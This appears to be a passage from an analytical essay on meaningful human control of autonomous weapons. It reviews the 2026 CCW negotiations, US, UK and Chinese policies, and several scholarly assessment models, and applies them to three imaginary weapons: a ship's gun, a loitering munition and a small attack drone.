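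Some flexibility is reasonable because no single rule suits every weapon, but the measures already leave much to each state. Making the list compulsory would only require each state to set and justify its own limits on area, duration and target types. If states also choose which kinds of control to apply, each will set the standard for judging its own weapons.

Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches" and argued that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not settle the remaining disputes. According to Reaching Critical Will, Article 36 had earlier said that phrases such as "meaningful human control" are shorthand and need more specific obligations to give them substance. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegations to attach the word "human" to control as well as judgement, and to keep the provisions on deactivation and on who may change a weapon's targets. Although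 it lost some of these points, Human Rights Watch considers the final report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, as do Austria and several other governments that had wanted more.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's parties met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. Support for negotiations had grown quickly. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) traces the rise from 42 countries in September 2025. By September 2026, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties (about 55 per cent). Stop Killer Robots later counted 98, but included states that are only "open to" negotiating a binding instrument.

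The convention works by consensus, so a majority is not enough. JURIST reports that the United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing law already governs these weapons. Reuters (2026), in *'Killer robots'*, names Israel as another opponent of binding rules.

On 21 November the parties agreed on a compromise that gives the GGE a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to draw up an international instrument. States will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots criticised the delay. A diplomat from a country that wants new laws told Reuters that the result was disappointing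 but "could have been much worse".

The compromise moves the work from listing elements to drafting an instrument, but any state that opposes making the instrument binding can still block it at the end. The drafters will also have to decide whether to restore the measures that governments removed in September.

In the same month, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the two leaders agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. "Involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a mission the day before.

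### National rules

For now, the most detailed requirements are national. The best known is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Sari (2026) cites the edition of 25 January 2023.

Under that edition, senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the weapon enters service. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. At the first review, the officials consider whether the design allows appropriate human judgment, whether the weapon can keep its attacks within the intended time and area, and how the developers plan to test it. At the second, they look for test results, training and operating procedures.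 The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review.

There are exemptions for semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode, for supervised weapons that defend bases, vessels and vehicles against attacking equipment, and for non-lethal, non-kinetic attacks on equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack. The three example weapons would therefore receive different treatment:

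| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Ship's close-in gun** | No, if it fires only at equipment | Operators supervise it while it defends the ship |
| **Loitering munition** | Yes | It selects its own vehicle after launch |
| **Small attack drone** | No, if it has no autonomous mode | An operator selects the individual target |

These results mostly make sense, since the munition selects its own target. But the drone does not need senior review, even though its operator may be unable to correct a mistake during the final run. Ordinary testing and legal review would have to address that problem. The directive is also department policy, so a later administration can rewrite it without the agreement of Congress or any other country.

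British policy is less specific about procedure. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the UK Ministry of Defence opposes weapons that operate without meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle. Under the policy, this involvement can be live supervision or operating limits that people set in advance. A munition with no communications link to an operator could therefore comply if the ministry judged its limits appropriate to the place and task.

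In a 2022 working paper for the GGE, China set out a much narrower category of forbidden weapons. A weapon is unacceptable if it is lethal, operates without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. An acceptable weapon remains under human control, and people can suspend it at any time. A loitering munition without a recall link does not meet the definition of an acceptable weapon, because nobody can suspend it after launch. But if its software is frozen and it can distinguish military vehicles from most others, it does not meet every criterion for an unacceptable weapon either.

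## How the separate findings become one verdict

China's two categories leave the loitering munition unclassified, and an assessor who examines functions one at a time can also end up without a verdict. The crew of the ship's gun have full authority but almost no time to intervene, while the drone's operator chooses the target but may be unable to change that choice. To reach a verdict, the assessor needs a rule about which strengths can make up for which weaknesses.

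### Strict control as the default

*Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) turns the three purposes of human control into three roles that people must always fill. They must stop malfunctions from causing harm (the "fail-safe actor"), be open to criminal responsibility if the weapon's use breaks the law (the "accountability attractor"), and make the decisions that affect lives, including those of enemy soldiers (the "moral agency enactor"). Because all three roles are required, a clear chain of responsibility cannot make up for a missing fail-safe.

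Amoroso and Tamburrini apply the roles through if–then rules. The "if" part describes what the weapon's mission is, where it will operate and how it works. The "then" part sets one of the five levels of control that they adapted from Sharkey. By default, a person must choose the target (level 1 or 2). A weapon may operate at a lower level only if states have agreed on an exception for that kind of weapon and use. They suggest these exceptions:

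- **Level 3**, at which a person approves the machine's choice, could be enough for planned attacks on targets that people have already selected. It could also be enough for attacks on people or crewed vehicles in places without civilians, because somebody could still check for wounded or surrendering soldiers.
- **Level 4**, at which a person can only veto, could be enough for weapons that do nothing but defend against equipment.
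- **Level 5**, with no human involvement after activation, is unacceptable unless the area and time are so limited that the choice of target still reliably traces back to a person.

Loitering, learning and swarming make a weapon less predictable, so they count in favour of the stricter levels.

The British Brimstone missile shows how strict this is. In one mode, it searches for targets inside a "kill box" drawn by an operator. It cannot loiter, so the operator must already believe that targets are there. Amoroso and Tamburrini still consider the missile to be choosing the target, and advise against an exception. They point out that an earlier Brimstone, which had only this mode, was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had it modified so that people could select targets by laser. By contrast, they put a salvo against one particular line of tanks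 at level 1, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves.

The Red Cross proposal would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those that are unpredictable by design, and limit the rest. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's default, a weapon that nobody has thought of yet would need strict control until states agreed otherwise. This sensibly puts the burden of proof on whoever wants less control. But states have not agreed on any exceptions, so the ship's gun would violate the default as soon as the default took effect, unless negotiators had first written in an exception, which a rival navy could refuse to accept.

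The wording of an exception also matters. The 2021 article reserves level 4 for defence against equipment. Amoroso and Tamburrini's earlier report, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, allows it for defending "human-occupied sites or vehicles". A gun that protects an uncrewed vessel from missiles fits only the 2021 wording, and one that protects a crewed ship from piloted aircraft fits only the earlier wording.

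### How the elements depend on one another

Jonathan Kwik, a legal scholar, drew on proposals from 2013 to 2021 by governments, organisations and academics for *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*. Kwik found five recurring elements and arranged them in the order in which a commander deals with them:

1. **Awareness.** The commander understands the weapon, the place and how each will affect the other, including what the enemy may do to interfere.
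2. **Choice of weapon.** The commander decides whether to use this weapon at all.
3. **Control of context.** The commander limits the weapon's settings, area and time, and may keep a live link to it.
4. **Prediction.** The commander can foresee the likely effects.
5. **Accountability.** Somebody can fairly answer for the result.

Awareness informs the choice of weapon and the limits on its use. Awareness and limits together make prediction possible. Accountability depends on both the knowledge gained through awareness and prediction and the act that caused the harm, which consists of choosing the weapon and setting its limits. A commander who knew how the weapon behaved and still chose it for the wrong place cannot shift responsibility for the harm to the machine.

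In the farm case, the commander never received the report on the retrained classifier and therefore misunderstood the munition, allowed a six-hour search and failed to foresee the strike on the trailer. An assessor using five separate criteria would record several failures here, whereas one using Kwik's model would trace them all to the first step. But the model covers only the operational phase and focuses on the person who deploys the weapon, so it does not assess the office that failed to forward the report.

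The model also lets a commander who understands a weapon poorly compensate by restricting its use more tightly. But a commander who doesn't know how a weapon fails can't tell which restrictions would help. Kwik also cites an argument, made with Tom van Engers in 2021, that a lack of transparency could by itself rule out any lawful use. A peer reviewer of *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* thought the article might still underestimate the problem of opaque AI. Kwik leaves open whether a live link is always necessary, since the proposals contradict one another on this.

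### Adding up scores

A numerical method comes from *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, by Nayak, Malik and colleagues. It gives a weapon between 0 and 1 for understanding (*U*), prediction (*P*), override (*O*), time (*T*) and audit (*A*), then combines the scores:

total = 0.25*U* + 0.25*P* + 0.30*O* + 0.10*T* + 0.10*A*

The pass mark depends on π, the probability that the target most likely to be civilian really is civilian:

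pass mark = 0.70π + 0.28

The 0.28 comes from the weight for override and an assumed minimum ratio of 15 to 1 between military advantage and harm. No court has adopted that ratio. The pass mark is 0.875 if π is 0.85, and 0.98 for wholly civilian targets. A high total cannot make an attack lawful, because the law forbids attacking an object that is probably civilian, no matter how well people control the weapon.

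Nayak and colleagues say they found no published study of relative weights that matches their five elements. They gave override the largest weight because the EU's AI Act and Red Cross guidance both emphasise the ability to stop a system. That emphasis is a good reason to include override, but it does not show that override is three times as important as time. They designed a panel of 8 to 15 experts to set the weights but did not convene it.

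The next table applies the formula to the three running examples. The scores are invented but follow the paper's scoring guide, which requires an interval of hours or more for a full mark on time.

| Element | Weight | Ship's gun | Loitering munition | Small attack drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0.25 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Prediction | 0.25 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Override | 0.30 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
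| Time | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Audit | 0.10 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Weighted total** | | **0.90** | **0.40** | **0.70** |
| **Weakest element** | | **0** | **0** | **0** |

The gun passes the 0.875 mark although nobody has time to stop a particular shot. It gets full marks for override because the crew always have a working switch. Any weapon with perfect scores elsewhere could pass with a zero for time, since that zero lowers the total by only 0.10 and the pass mark allows a loss of 0.125. Equal weights of 0.20 would reduce the problem but not remove it. The pass mark would then be about 0.867 and a weapon with a zero for time would fail, but one with a score of one third for time could still pass.

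In a footnote, Nayak and colleagues show that a system with an override score of only 0.60 can pass, and they require a separate check that each element reaches its own minimum. At a pass mark of 0.875, the minimum is about 0.93 for override and 0.85 for every other element. But their proposed treaty wording includes only the total, so a state could rely on the total in its defence and leave out the check.

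The total also identifies poor control more reliably than good control. In the paper, all 11 real cyber operations score between 0.19 and 0.66, while an imaginary, well-governed defensive system scores 0.91. When three runs of a language model scored the same cases, every real operation failed again, and the imaginary system also failed, with scores of only 0.80 to 0.82. The runs agreed closely, but they may well share the same mistakes because they came from the same model.

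Judged against Kwik's model, this score seems to have two further problems when used for weapons. Prediction depends partly on understanding, so the formula counts the same knowledge twice. The formula also has no separate element for limits on area and duration, which are the main form of control over a weapon that nobody can supervise.

### Judging by the weakest element

An assessor could instead give each weapon the score of its weakest element, so that its strengths could not hide a lack of time. But all three weapons would then score zero. The assessor would have to reject a missile defence that few people object to, and would give it the same score as a munition searching blindly near a town. Nayak and colleagues encounter the same difficulty with fast network defences, which are often designed without a real-time override. They consider either accepting the low score as a fair warning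 or setting a separate standard for defences.

It makes sense to keep the weakest-element rule for weapons but allow specific substitutions. Control before launch can replace control during the attack if people know how the weapon fails, have limited its place, time and targets so tightly that a supervisor would very rarely need to step in, and have recorded who set those limits. Nothing can replace knowledge of how the weapon fails, because the limits depend on it. This rule combines Kwik's idea of compensation with Amoroso and Tamburrini's demand that exceptions be explicit, though Amoroso and Tamburrini would also require states to agree on each exception.

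### The three weapons assessed

The assessment below applies this rule to three imaginary cases. The gun is in automatic mode on the open sea. The munition searches the edge of a town for six hours, with a recall link but no pictures. The drone flies at 20 metres per second, and its operator marks a vehicle from 400 metres away. Because the supervisors are imaginary, they haven't been tested with planted errors, so the supervision column describes the best they could do.

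| Weapon and function | Authority | Time to intervene | Supervision | Control at other stages | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gun:** navigation | Crew steer | Minutes | Crew know the ship's position | Captain chooses the route | Adequate |
| **Gun:** sensing and classification | Machine applies a fixed rule; crew may switch it off | Too little to check a match | Crew can check the airspace beforehand | Tested limits on speed and heading; zones for friendly and civilian aircraft | Adequate at sea |
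| **Gun:** engagement | Veto | Seconds | No useful check on a single shot | Decision to turn on automatic mode | Adequate through earlier control |
| **Gun:** accountability | Captain and crew answer | Not applicable | Ship's logs normally survive | Orders and test reports | Adequate |
| **Munition:** navigation | Machine, inside a boundary; operators may recall it | Hours, but no cue to act on | Nobody sees it drift | Boundary with a margin for error | Adequate if the margin is large enough |
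| **Munition:** sensing and classification | Machine; nobody reviews the match | None without a cue | None | Target profile, training data, tests | Inadequate |
| **Munition:** engagement | Veto by recall only | None without a cue | None | Limits too loose for a town | Inadequate |
| **Munition:** accountability | Commander answers | Not applicable | Strike destroys the onboard log | Signed order and test reports | Doubtful |
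| **Drone:** navigation | Machine steers; operator may take over | Up to 20 seconds while the link works | Operator watches the video | Tests of the tracking software | Adequate |
| **Drone:** sensing and classification | Operator identifies the vehicle; machine follows it | Ends when the operator marks the vehicle, unless the link holds | One person with one picture | Camera quality and operator training | Adequate if the picture is clear |
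| **Drone:** engagement | Consent, then veto, then nobody | Up to 20 seconds; none without the link | Possible only with video | Limit on marking distance | Adequate on a short run |
| **Drone:** accountability | Operator and commander answer | Not applicable | Video survives up to the loss of the link, if the unit records it | Orders and training records | Adequate if recorded |

**The gun passes on the open sea.** Its engagement function would fail if the assessor looked only at the last few seconds, but the crew understand the rule it applies, few other objects fit that rule, and the captain decides when automatic mode is on. Two competent assessors could still disagree about how long automatic mode may stay on. One might accept a whole watch, while the other might require the crew to recheck the airspace every ten minutes because aircraft move quickly. They could also disagree about piloted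 aircraft, which the two versions of Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception treat differently. Near a crowded quay, falling debris would be a reason to fail the gun even if it identified every missile correctly.

**The munition fails the assessment near the town.** On the earlier figures for this search, its first alarm would be false about four times in five, and nobody would see the object before the strike. The recall command doesn't help because the operators wouldn't know when to use it. Better records would improve accountability but wouldn't protect civilian drivers.

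The verdict changes if the commander sends the same munition over open sea for 20 minutes with a profile for missile boats. The expected number of false alarms is then about one per thousand flights, so the munition passes if its makers have tested that profile. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2024) similarly treats human control as varying between settings, rather than as a yes-or-no property of a machine. But assessors would disagree most about this case. Amoroso and Tamburrini's view of Brimstone suggests they would want a person to choose the boat, whereas Wood would probably accept the commander's limits. More testing could not settle this, because they disagree about whether control before launch is enough.

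**The drone passes when the run is short and the picture is clear.** With the camera described earlier, a six-metre lorry is about 30 pixels long at 400 metres but only six at 2,000 metres. Marking the vehicle from 2,000 metres would give the operator a much worse picture, and the link could fail at any point in a 100-second flight instead of a 20-second one. A limit on marking distance addresses both problems, but it gives the enemy more opportunity to jam the drone before the operator can mark anything.

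Amoroso and Tamburrini would put the drone at level 1 from either distance, because a person has selected the target. An assessor who took their fail-safe role literally might be stricter, since nobody can correct a mistake once the link fails. Another might compare the last 20 seconds with the flight of a shell. I expect these assessors to agree about an isolated armoured vehicle but disagree about a lorry near a clinic.

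Exercises with experts have produced similar disagreements. SIPRI brought together 25 military lawyers and government advisers, along with other specialists, to discuss variations of two imaginary loitering munitions, one aimed at armour and the other at people. According to *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bruun, 2024), they agreed that people must comply with the law and answer for violations, but differed over acceptable targets, surroundings and ways of processing data. Some disagreements came from different readings of the law, others from ethics or security policy. Participants often based limits on ethical concerns without explaining those concerns in much depth.

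A larger set of exercises, reported in *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand, 2021), was closer to an assessment by function. In four scenarios with different targets and risks to civilians, 198 experts from 75 countries chose one of four levels of human control for each step of an attack, from finding the target to assessing the result. Technical experts judged which level was feasible, military experts which was useful, and lawyers which was permissible. Two experts could therefore recommend different levels without disagreeing about any fact. An assessor should state whether the verdict concerns feasibility, usefulness or permissibility, and what evidence would change it.

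### Is the standard too vague to apply?

Musco Eklund (2020), in *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, concluded that the concept was not yet defined well enough to base regulation on. Words such as "predictability" and "understanding" have no fixed meaning, and governments disagree about whether operators must always be able to cancel an attack. Musco Eklund also warned that a definition might conflict with the use of existing, uncontroversial weapons.

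Kwik answers that much of the vagueness comes from presenting the elements as separate demands. Every organisation has its own list, and the lists look incompatible until someone works out how the items relate. The argument is persuasive for "predictability", which becomes more definite once an assessor asks what a commander knew and what limits followed from that knowledge. It doesn't help with the live link, where the disagreement is real.

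The standard also becomes less vague when an assessor applies it to one function in one place. An armed force can test whether a munition's operator can see an ambulance and stop the dive within 20 seconds, but it is hard to say whether "the munition is under meaningful human control." Some vagueness remains, because no test can establish how many false alarms are acceptable. The law of armed conflict has the same difficulty with "excessive" harm and "feasible" precautions, and commanders still have to apply those words. An assessor should set the acceptable error rate before seeing the results, because it is tempting to choose one that a finished weapon already meets.

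Assessors can use Musco Eklund's warning to check any method. If applying the method leads them to judge control of the ship's gun on the open sea inadequate, they should find out why before trusting its other verdicts. But wide acceptance of a weapon doesn't prove that control over it is adequate. People may accept an old weapon partly because its mistakes have been rare or far from public view.

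### Can a checklist certify control that is absent?

The munition near the town could score well on a badly written checklist even though nobody can prevent a wrong strike. It has a trained operator, a recall command, a legal review, a geographic limit and a signed order.

Assessors of AI companies face a similar problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies' safety policies by whether they describe the required processes, and acknowledges that a company could score well with processes that don't work. For example, the company might promise an outside audit and then hire auditors who lack expertise or independence. Even with detailed criteria, reasonable evaluators may disagree about whether a passage meets them.

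Kwik describes how this happens with weapons. An operator may be present but know too little about the system, trust it too much or lack information about the surroundings. A checklist that asks only whether there is an operator misses all of these. Its questions should therefore require evidence of performance:

| Weak question | Better question |
|---|---|
| Is there a stop command? | In what share of realistic trials did it take effect in time? |
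| Does a person approve each target? | How many planted errors did that person stop? |
| Has the commander had training? | Can the commander explain where this version of the weapon fails? |
| Are there limits on area and time? | How many civilian objects would probably enter during the search? |
| Does the system keep a log? | Could an outside team trace a practice strike from the stored records? |

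Even with better questions, the results can mislead if a manufacturer trains operators on the planted errors or runs the trials in good weather with no jamming. Someone independent of the manufacturer and the unit should therefore choose the test cases, and the operators should not know them in advance.

The evaluation of AI companies also published the reasoning and passages behind each score so that readers could challenge it. Armed forces will often want to keep a weapon's weaknesses secret, which is reasonable when an enemy could exploit them. They could still give the full results to a security-cleared reviewer outside the chain of command, who would have the power to reject the verdict.
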